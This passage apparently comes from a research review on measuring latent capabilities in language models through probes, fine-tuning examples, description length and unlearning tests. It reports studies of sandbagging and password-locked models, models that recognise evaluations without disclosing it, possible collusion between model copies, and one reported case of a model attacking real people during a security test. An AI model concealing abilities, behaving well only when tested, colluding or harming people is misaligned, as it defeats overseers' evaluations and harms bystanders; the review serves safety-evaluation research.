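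Erasing a property doesn't solve the first problem either. In the toy example, the probe's direction combined truth and popular belief. Removing that direction from the activations would erase both features for Lisbon and Lyon, but the remaining number would still have opposite signs for Sydney and Reno. If the model's answers about Lisbon then changed, losing either feature could be the cause.

### Which control answers which objection?

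Each control helps with a particular objection, and passing one is little evidence against the others. The hardest objection to answer is that a probe has found what people would believe. Testers can simulate this problem by training the probe on easy questions and testing it on hard ones whose answers they know but have withheld, though this can't show what the probe does on questions nobody can check.

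| Objection | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the task by itself | Random labels for each word, and an untrained copy of the network | Which feature of the trained model the probe found |
| The probe found another feature that fits the labels | Test examples on which that feature and truth differ, as in Canavan and colleagues | Rival features that nobody thought to test |
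| The probe found what the model is about to say | Test prompts on which the model answers wrongly, as in Mallen and colleagues | Whether the probe tracks truth or human belief |
| The probe found what people would believe | Hard questions with known answers that typical labellers would get wrong | Questions that nobody can check |
| The probe responds to an extra word | A meaningless word in place of "not", as in Sadiekh and colleagues | Any feature that also reverses under negation |
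| Earlier training put the property there | Random word vectors, as in Ravichander and colleagues | Whether the model uses the property |
| The model does not use the property | Erasing it and measuring the change in outputs, as in Elazar and colleagues | Whether the erasure also removed something else |

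## How few examples does fine-tuning need to bring out a hidden ability?

A probe reads a single property from a model's activations, so it can't show whether the model can write a working program. Fine-tuning can, because the fine-tuned model has to write the program itself. But fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so it can teach the model something new. When a model improves, the tester has to work out how much of the ability it already had. The clearest evidence on this comes from models in which researchers hid an ability on purpose.

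### Abilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated the answers of a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to check that the ability is still there, and the score with the password gives them a ceiling for measuring any other way of bringing it out.

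Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would make the model show it. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability itself.

They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct demonstrations, without the password. The last column of the table shows how many demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance.

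| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often 1 |
| Maths problems | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Often 1 |
| Explaining mistakes in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Very few, but the score stayed well below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

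On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations because each answer is less informative and easier to memorize. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. At 2 bits per token, a single 300-token program would also carry 600 bits. The tasks may therefore differ much less in how many bits they need than in how many examples they need.

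Fine-tuning also unlocked abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. After fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area of maths, a model did about as well on the other areas as if the demonstrations had come from every area. Unlocking also spread between code and maths, and between subjects in the multiple-choice questions, though less evenly. It spread even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

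This suggests that the demonstrations switched the model from answering like a weak model to answering well, rather than improving its maths or coding. A model that has learned both behaviours can switch after very few examples. The number of examples a locked model needs therefore mostly measures how easy the switch is to find. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers also raised the score slightly, so training may sometimes disturb the lock even when the examples are no better than the model's current answers. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this explains only a small part of their results.

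### When a few demonstrations are not enough

The quality of the demonstrations can matter more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that is often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the ceiling, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The problem was milder when the task was to explain mistakes in code. The reference explanations were correct, but the locked model probably couldn't imitate them well. It came close to the ceiling when fine-tuned on explanations in the style it had learned during locking.

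Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good answer but a tester can recognize one. The model generates answers and trains on those that succeed. This often recovered most of the hidden performance, but it failed when the locked model's visible answers were too poor. On maths, the model locked to imitate Pythia 1B rarely produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward.

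Most of these locks were added by fine-tuning a model that already had the ability, so they may be shallow. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence, and locked some of them from the start of training. Those networks needed two to four times as much data to unlock. An ability that nobody hid deliberately might take even more data to bring out, because the locked models had recently practised answering well.

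Results on larger models are mixed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners hid abilities in some models and another team tried to identify those models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. Two of the models were locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning them on one correct demonstration of a test recovered all the hidden performance on that test.

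Training on one demonstration sometimes raised scores by more than the password did. On a set of computer-security puzzles, one locked model scored 13 percentage points higher with the password but about 35 points higher after the training, so at least 20 of those points must have come from something other than the lock. Two models with nothing hidden also gained 10 points on one test each. On noughts and crosses, one demonstration taught most models to win, raising their scores to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

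The count of one example also leaves out the test labels, which the team used to choose which version of the model to report. They trained on the demonstration for many passes and kept the version that scored highest on the test itself. Choosing the best of several noisy scores would also make models with no hidden ability appear to improve.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, got much less reliable results using 4 to 16 demonstrations. They told Qwen3-32B to answer badly, then fine-tuned all of its weights. Its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test rose from 27% to an average of 64%, with a spread of ±19 points across five runs. On science questions the spread was ±32 points, so a tester who made only one run could have badly misjudged the model's ability.

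On two password-locked Mistral models, fine-tuning did worse than a prompt with worked examples:

| Locked model | Fine-tuning all weights | Five examples in the prompt | Niyigaba and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| Instruction-tuned | 18% | 51% | 52% |

Their method trained a small number of new weights on the same number of demonstrations as the full fine-tuning. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information, but full fine-tuning failed to use it. These were all multiple-choice tests, on which Greenblatt and colleagues had also needed hundreds of examples.

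*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stronger lock, and the ranking reverses for models that have it. On the base version of one such model, Niyigaba and colleagues reached 58% by fine-tuning all weights and 27% with five examples in the prompt. When Hofstätter and colleagues used this lock to hide the ability to write code, only fine-tuning and a related method that trains a model not to refuse requests recovered it.

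A hidden ability can sometimes be brought out without changing the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a method of altering activations while the model runs did as well as fine-tuning on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning* argues that the same examples can teach a behaviour more or less robustly depending on their format. Its test case is chess, with each game written either as one record or as a conversation of alternating moves.

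The number of examples that a tester reports is an upper limit on the number needed, because a better method may work with fewer.

### Counting bits instead of examples

A count of demonstrations treats a multiple-choice letter and a page of code as equal. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length (EDL) measures both in bits. It starts from the online code, in which the model predicts each training label before learning from it, and subtracts what the finished model would pay for the same number of new labels:

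EDL = MDL − n · L_test

Here MDL is the length of the online code for the n training labels, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source. EDL is therefore the extra code length due to learning along the way. In the example of 160 yes/no labels, the online codes for A and B are 30 and 57 bits. Both learners end at a loss of 0.1 bits per label, or 16 bits for 160 labels, so the EDLs are 14 and 41 bits.

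These equal the surplus description lengths from the same example, because both learners reached the tolerance. Surplus description length (SDL) subtracts a target loss, which Donoway and colleagues take to be the best achievable loss, L*. EDL subtracts the loss that training actually reached, so

EDL = SDL − n · (L_test − L*)

Because EDL uses the achieved loss, a low value can mean either that there was little to learn or that the model learned little. After 20 labels, B's online code is 19 bits and its loss on new examples is still 0.7, so its EDL is 19 − (20 × 0.7) = 5 bits, compared with an SDL of 17. The tester therefore has to consider EDL together with the improvement in performance.

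Dividing EDL by the drop in loss gives a figure that is easier to interpret. B's loss falls by 0.9 bits over the 160 labels, and 41 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 46. A model that stayed at B's starting loss for 46 examples and then suddenly reached B's final loss would have the same EDL. For A, the figure is 16. EDL per example is a lower bound on how much the loss improves, because the equation in Donoway and colleagues' paper writes the improvement as EDL per example plus a term that is never negative, although the paper introduces it as an upper bound.

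### Random labels

EDL should be zero when there is nothing to learn. If coin tosses decided the 160 labels, a model that gave each answer a probability of ½ would need 1 bit to encode each training label and 1 bit for each new one, so its EDL would be 160 − 160 × 1 = 0. The online code would still be 160 bits long, even though the model had learned nothing.

Memorizing the training labels can change a model's loss on new ones, although Donoway and colleagues say it doesn't and conclude that the result also holds for a model that memorizes. A model that has memorized coin tosses may become confident about new ones as well. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.9 each time, its loss on new tosses averages about 1.74 bits per label. If its loss stayed at 1 bit per label during the first pass through the 160 labels and it became overconfident only later, its EDL would be 160 − 278 = −118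 bits. Their theorem that expected EDL is never negative assumes that training doesn't make predictions on new examples worse, and they treat a negative value as a sign that it has.

EDL can also be positive with random labels if the model has to learn the format. A language model may at first spread its probability over many possible replies, so encoding the labels takes extra bits until it learns that every answer is "yes" or "no". Shuffling the labels keeps the format but removes the relation between inputs and labels, so any remaining EDL estimates how much of the original EDL came from learning the format. In the experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarize, shuffling reduced EDL to nearly zero.

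### How much can one label provide?

Donoway and colleagues argue that one example can be enough when its label is surprising and identifies one rule among many. They are wrong to extend this to the average label, because such surprising labels are rare.

Suppose a model is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules, and there is a question to which only one of the rules answers "yes". If the correct answer turns out to be "yes", the model has identified the rule and gained 10 bits. But that happens only once in 1,024 times. Otherwise the answer is "no", which eliminates a single rule. The average gain is

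(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × log₂(1,024/1,023) ≈ 0.011 bits

A question that divides the rules into two equal halves does much better, since either answer provides 1 bit.

Donoway and colleagues' formal statement has a related problem. It assumes that exactly one rule fits the observed label and that equal numbers of rules predict each possible label. Both assumptions can be true only if there are as many rules as labels. For a yes/no label that means two rules, and choosing between them takes 1 bit. The statement also limits each example's contribution to EDL to the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which is 1 bit for a yes/no label.

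The mistake doesn't undermine EDL itself, because the online code uses 10 bits to encode the surprising "yes", exactly as much as the answer reveals about the rule. One-demonstration results can still be explained too. A demonstration can contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own code length, and a tester who deliberately picks a revealing example adds information through the choice.

### Elicitation and teaching over time

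Donoway and colleagues predict that EDL per example will fall steadily as the dataset grows if training elicits an existing ability, but may rise first if training teaches a new one. Between them, A and B show both patterns. In the table, A and B are assumed to stay at a loss of 0.1 bits after 160 labels.

| Training examples | EDL per example, A | EDL per example, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 bits | 0.10 bits |
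| 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 160 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Each new example teaches A less than the one before. B's predictions barely improve over its first ten examples, and they get better only once it has seen enough to piece together the rule. Donoway and colleagues compare teaching to collecting a full set of cards. If a task has 50 separate parts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all, and it can't do the whole task reliably before then.

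The answer format can hide the pattern, because a model usually learns the format quickly and EDL per example may fall at first even when the rest of the task is new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer.

The pattern also depends on the smallest dataset the tester tries. If a learner guesses until it has seen n₀ examples and then predicts perfectly, its EDL per example is zero before n₀, jumps to its peak at n₀, and then falls in proportion to 1/n. Every such learner has a peak, so a steadily falling curve means only that the peak came before the first measurement. The curve's shape is therefore closely related to the number of examples needed, but the tester doesn't have to choose a tolerance to use it.

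Donoway and colleagues report that the two patterns appeared consistently in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and with TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, measures EDL on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum performance.

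These findings would be circular if the researchers had called a task elicited because it needed few bits. One experiment avoids this by first training a model on multiplication in a different notation. This training reduced the information thresholds on the later task by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This result is the best evidence that a small number of bits reflects earlier knowledge, since the researchers had supplied that knowledge themselves.

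Smaller studies of reasoning are harder to interpret. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of an early OpenAI reasoning model, and takes this as a sign that the ability was already in the weights. It concludes that later training cannot elicit an ability the model never acquired in its original training. That is true by definition, but later training could still teach the model that ability.

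*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* brought out substantial reasoning in a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, using only 29 examples of step-by-step reasoning. With the same approach, the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved only slightly or got worse. The larger model may have had more latent ability, or may have been better at learning from long demonstrations. Measuring EDL on a task that is new to all three models could help distinguish these explanations.

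### How many weights have to change?

The number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that training has to change limits how much information it can put into a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) compared pretrained models with fully fine-tuned versions, then trained only a random selection of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The results fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, across several types of task and model.

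At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text. That is far too little for the facts needed to answer a wide range of science questions, so most of the knowledge must have been in the model already. But 1,600 bits might be enough to encode a simple procedure. Fine-tuning may also recover part of the difference by teaching the model the required answer format, which a model with no further training often fails to follow.

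The number of parameters that fine-tuning changes doesn't determine how many examples it uses, so having few examples is a different constraint from having little storage. A researcher could use thousands of labelled examples to find the right values for 100 parameters, or change billions of weights with a single demonstration.

The number of parameters that need adjusting also depends on more than what the model knows. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trained image networks by adjusting a limited number of random combinations of their weights. Sorting photographs into 100 categories took more combinations than sorting them into 10, although the two networks were almost the same size. A harder task can therefore increase the number even when the model's earlier knowledge is the same.

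EDL connects the two kinds of count. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while keeping the original weights fixed. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL per trained parameter passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that is a total EDL of 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and more than a million bits for teaching.

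The teaching threshold is roughly what we would expect if the adapter were running out of storage capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Both figures are for whole models rather than adapters.

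The elicitation threshold is 20 to 360 times lower than these estimates, so a lack of space can't easily explain it. Donoway and colleagues attribute the difference to elicitation requiring less information, but that should make an adapter less likely to run out of space. Perhaps an adapter at the elicitation threshold fails for another reason, such as being unable to change the model's behaviour in the right way. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds are empirical and lack a theoretical explanation, so a tester shouldn't yet use them to decide whether an ability was latent.

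### Does removed knowledge come back?

Unlearning methods are supposed to remove particular knowledge, such as dangerous facts, from a trained model. But as with password-locked models, a model that no longer gives an answer may still know it. Researchers have tested this by measuring how many training steps or examples it takes before the model gives the answers again.

Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this test lacks a reliable figure for how many examples a model without the knowledge would need. If the knowledge returns after 50 examples, we therefore can't tell whether 50 is few. The natural comparison is a model trained without the facts, but repeating the original training is usually impractical. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow fine-tuning, which would raise the count even if all the knowledge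 were still there.

To avoid teaching the model the answers they are testing, the researchers train it on some of the removed facts and test it on others. Suppose the facts are the years in which unrelated events took place. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal the year of another, so if training on some of the years restores the model's answers about the rest, those answers must have come from its weights. Because the facts are independent, this holds even with hundreds of training examples.

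They say a method has removed the founding year of the World Health Organization only if the resulting weights would have been the same, on average, had the organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. This means the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be 0 bits.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods on historical dates, general knowledge and a filtered set of questions about hazardous subjects. They trained on 628 of the facts and tested on 157 others. They measured

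recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the rest of the model's performance. Most of this knowledge had therefore been hidden rather than removed.

The ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Measured from the 25% expected from guessing, the recovery would be about 79%. Deeb and Roger also selected the learning rate that worked best on the test facts. Neither point changes the conclusion, since a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to chance.

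Facts that Deeb and Roger added by fine-tuning, such as the birth years of invented people, seemed easier to unlearn than facts from the original training. An evaluation that uses only added facts may therefore overestimate how well a method works on knowledge from the original training.

Fine-tuning revealed knowledge that probes missed. After unlearning with RMU, which disturbs the activations on harmful prompts, earlier researchers' probes could no longer read the knowledge accurately, but other researchers could still recover it with carefully written prompts. A probe uses only the activations that a particular input produces, so it can miss a fact that is still in the weights but no longer affects those activations.

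Sometimes no training is necessary. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods and found that they tended either to leave knowledge that returned when the model gave more emphasis to certain keywords in the prompt, or to seriously damage the model's other abilities.

Deeb and Roger's test is stronger evidence of latent knowledge than a low example count, because the training examples can't supply the answers. But a low recovery rate would be weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone, since a method could hide each fact separately, so that restoring some wouldn't restore the rest. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has retained a skill such as arithmetic, because practising some sums would teach it to do others.

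## Is the number of examples a better safety measure than asking the model directly?

Asking a model a question takes almost no effort, but counting examples requires labels, training runs and access to the model's activations or weights. The count is therefore worth measuring only if evaluators can learn something about risk from it that they can't learn from the model's answer. In experiments comparing the two approaches, researchers often extract more knowledge with probes than with prompts, but how much more depends on the number of labels used to train the probe and the quality of the prompts.

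### Probes and prompts on the same task

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared several methods on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in text, to tell right from wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The main methods were:

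- **Direct question.** Add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text and compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".
- **Ordinary probe.** Train a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of the text.
- **Prompted probe.** Add the question, then train a linear classifier on the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer.

The prompted probe generally needed the fewest labels, and its lead over the ordinary probe was largest when labels were scarce. Asking the model directly was a strong baseline, but every type of probe could beat it with enough training data, with the largest margin on the factual questions.

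Tillman and Mossing suggest that a question in the prompt makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. The probe then needs labels only to learn how to read that information. A prompted probe can also use knowledge in the weights that the text alone wouldn't bring into the activations, so the number of examples it needs measures something closer to what the model can work out when asked.

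The result on factual questions is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. Tillman and Mossing had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. In their data, whether an answer is correct therefore depends only on the question. A probe could do well by recognizing obscure questions, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

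They also say they probably underestimated how well the direct question can perform, because they put little effort into the wording and didn't let the model reason before answering. This affects any count of the examples a probe needs to match the direct answer. Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.75 with 20 examples and 0.90 with 320. It would need 20 examples to match a careless question that scores 0.75, but 320 to match a careful one that scores 0.90. The activations are the same in both cases, but the careless tester would conclude that the model was hiding a lot.

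Labelled examples helped less in a prompt than in a probe's training set. Including up to 32 of them in the prompt didn't improve the model's direct answers, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make the answers worse. Tillman and Mossing did not fine-tune GPT-4o for comparison, but they mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

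### Answers that a model ranks correctly but doesn't give

Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem with the factual questions because their probe has to rank different answers to the same question. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, which seems to have misled Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how it scored six answers. The "asked if true" column gives the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

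| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Asked if true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Correct pairs | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

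The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, the usual cut-off, so a tester who used it to judge answers one at a time would have rejected all six. Hidden knowledge in this sense means knowing which answer is better, which may not be enough for a monitor that has to decide whether a single statement is true.

Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than measuring how likely it was to produce the answer, for all three models and all four types of fact. This method did especially well on Llama, which is largely why Llama's gap was only 14%. A tester can therefore find much of the knowledge that seems hidden by asking the model to check an answer rather than produce one.

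### Four examples against 1,600

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (October 2026) reported a large gap between probes and prompts in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They studied three yes/no properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. Together, these properties make eight classes. The table shows the percentage of 920 requests for which each method got all three right.

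| Model | Probe | Best classifier using only the text | Model's own answer, four examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 86.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 86.0 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 54.4 |

The probe's extra labels may explain most of the gap, though Choo and colleagues describe the information as "structured but silent". As the middle column shows, a classifier that learned from the words of the requests, without using any of the four models, also beat the models' own answers by 17 to 32 points. The probe and the text classifier both learned from 1,600 labelled requests. With eight equally common classes, each label carries 3 bits, so they had 4,800 bits of labels, compared with 12 bits from the four examples in the prompt, although the prompt also described the classes. A fairer test would give the model and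 the probe the same labels.

The activations do seem to contain information that the text classifiers missed. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got 58 to 62% completely right, compared with 39% for the best text classifier. One request asked about the contents of a report called "Current Stock". The title suggests a need for live data, but the request already contained the number. Choo and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own answers only on the main test, so it is unclear whether the models would also have been misled if asked directly.

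### What a count adds

If a model writes a working program when asked, it has the ability, and counting examples is unnecessary. If it fails, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability, is unfamiliar with the format or is deliberately withholding the ability. Counting examples can help distinguish these cases, as it did for the imaginary models A and B.

Safety evaluators usually want an upper limit on how dangerous a model will be. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, for example, defines a capability evaluation as one that sets such a limit for a particular deployment. A direct question gives a lower limit, because the model can do at least what it has just done. Fine-tuning on 50 examples also gives a lower limit, though usually a higher one. Either result can serve as an upper limit only if there is reason to think that nobody, including the model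 itself, will elicit more capability once it is deployed.

The number of examples needed can also change before the model's answers do. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10,000 demonstrations to bring out in one version of a model, 1,000 in the next and 100 in the one after that, while all three versions score no better than chance when asked directly. The falling count would show that the ability was getting closer to appearing in direct answers, although the newer versions might simply learn everything faster. An evaluator could check for this by measuring the count for a harmless task of similar difficulty.

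The strongest reason to look beyond a model's answers is that current models often suspect they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

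Models may recognize that they are being tested without disclosing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that such awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations, because a model that can both deceive and recognize a test may behave well only during the test.

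Given these percentages, an evaluator can't assume the model would have answered the same way outside a test. The percentages don't measure how often answers are false, because a model that suspects a test may still answer honestly. A probe doesn't rely on the model's willingness to answer, but if suspicion changes what the model computes, a probe trained on activations from tests may work less well in ordinary use.

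A prompted probe gives the model an extra monitoring prompt, which Tillman and Mossing warn could itself trigger collusion, with one copy of a model covering for another. An ordinary probe avoids this danger because it only reads activations that the model has already computed.

### What a question does better

A direct question needs no labels, so an evaluator can test many more abilities with it. Measuring a learning curve at four training sizes, with eight random sets of examples at each, takes 32 training runs for every ability. Those runs take little compute for a linear probe once somebody has written and labelled the examples. With fine-tuning, 100 abilities would take 3,200 runs, which may be too expensive for a large model. An evaluator can ask the same model 100 questions in minutes and measure learning curves only for the abilities where the answers are worrying.

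Asking questions also tests the model that people will use, including its refusals and its handling of unclear requests. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that users may gain little from knowledge that a probe can find. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly with their single most likely answer. When the probe picked the best of 1,000 generated answers, accuracy rose only to 23.7%. It would have risen to 32.0% if the researchers had added the correct answer to the candidates whenever the model failed to generate it. Most of the possible improvement was therefore unavailable to anyone who relied on the model to generate the answer.

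Finally, evaluators can get an answer by asking the model even when nobody can supply the correct labels needed to train a probe. They can't check that answer directly, but they can ask how the model reached it, look for contradictions and request evidence that a person can verify. The model could still tell people whatever they would believe, true or not, but its explanations give evaluators more to check than a probe, which gives only a score.

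### Who would bring the ability out?

Whether an evaluator should count examples depends on who might use the ability. Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation: putting an upper bound on what a human adversary could do with a model, and on what the model might do in deployment that it didn't do in the test. Human adversaries also differ in their access to the model, since most users can only write prompts while some people can change the weights.

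Direct questioning is the right way to measure the risk from ordinary users, provided that the testers are at least as skilled and persistent as those users. Redwood Research treats this as a comparison of labour and skill. For example, a team of 100 full-time testers probably outnumbers the lone terrorists it represents. The testers should also try worked examples in the prompt, since users can do that. A probe's score is weak evidence about this risk because users don't see activations.

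A small number of failed attempts is not enough, however. If a model fails to produce a dangerous answer in 1,000 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success is still about 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, 100,000 attempts could produce up to 300 successes. For many dangerous questions, the user would also have to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones, which lowers the risk by an amount the test doesn't measure.

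For someone who can fine-tune the model, the number of demonstrations matters much more. A rough estimate of the cost is

cost = n · c + t

where n is the number of demonstrations, c is the cost of obtaining one and t is the cost of training. If an expert charges £200 per demonstration, ten cost £2,000 and 10,000 cost £2 million. But if suitable demonstrations are already public, c is close to zero and even a large n is a weak barrier.

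The evaluator has to measure n by fine-tuning the model, because a probe can recognize a workable procedure but can't generate one. An attacker could use a probe to choose among procedures the model generates, but this helps only if one of them is good. A probe may also fail where fine-tuning succeeds, as happened with some of the unlearned models.

An estimate of n also goes out of date as training methods improve. While a developer controls the weights, it can repeat the test and respond if n falls. It can still repeat the test after publishing the weights, but it can't take the weights back. Redwood Research doubts that any developer's testers can substitute for the whole research community over time, so a developer who plans to publish the weights should allow for future methods that need fewer examples than today's.

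### When the model is the one concealing

If a model conceals an ability, asking it directly is the weakest of these measures, and fine-tuning is probably the best available. Redwood Research expects that few examples would be needed to train away deliberate underperformance, because "do not underperform" is a simple rule. The one-demonstration results for password-locked models fit that expectation, although a quick improvement doesn't show that a model was hiding the ability on purpose.

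A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the training examples have to include tasks on which the model would underperform, and they easily might not. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer who has ten dangerous tasks and randomly uses five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of them, such as colluding with another model, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set. Training would then never have penalized the underperformance, and the low score would look like a lack of ability.

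The developer could train on the task itself, but the model might then learn the task from the examples. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2 could learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in a prompt. Treating a newly learned ability as one the model already had overstates what the model could do, which is a fairly safe mistake when setting an upper limit on risk. But it makes the number of examples useless as a measure of latent knowledge.

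Average loss can also miss rare concealment. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.1 bits, and a model has learned the task perfectly but deliberately fails one question in 100, adding 5 bits of loss each time. Its average loss is 0.05 bits, which is within the tolerance, so the example count is the same as if it had answered every question honestly. An evaluator who cares about a few critical questions therefore has to score them separately.

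Human demonstrations may be the wrong examples to use. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Redwood Research argues that a model may perform much worse if it copies a person's approach than if it uses one suited to its strengths. An evaluator could then fine-tune on more and more demonstrations without reaching the target, and report that the model needs "more than n" examples for an ability it already had. Training on rewards can avoid this, but only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

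A capable model might also resist the training itself, so a count can't completely rule out concealment.

Some dangerous behaviour involves no hidden knowledge. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, if asked directly, that this would harm real people. The direct question brought out the relevant knowledge without any examples, but the model often didn't act on it. Neither a better question nor a lower number of examples would have predicted the attacks, so the researchers had to observe what the model did.

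### Readers that need no new labels

An ordinary probe needs new labels for each new concept. Some researchers instead train a general reader once, so that an evaluator can ask it new questions in plain language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned.

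Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter as follows:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, each to show a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context.
2. Train a single adapter on all the copies, so that each one describes its own behaviour when someone asks.
3. Train it further to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones.
4. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask about its behaviour.

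The last step needs no labelled examples, but the earlier ones used nearly 700 fine-tuned models. Comparing zero examples with a probe's 40 would be misleading without mentioning that earlier training. An evaluator who tests many models can reuse the training for all of them, as long as they come from the same base model.

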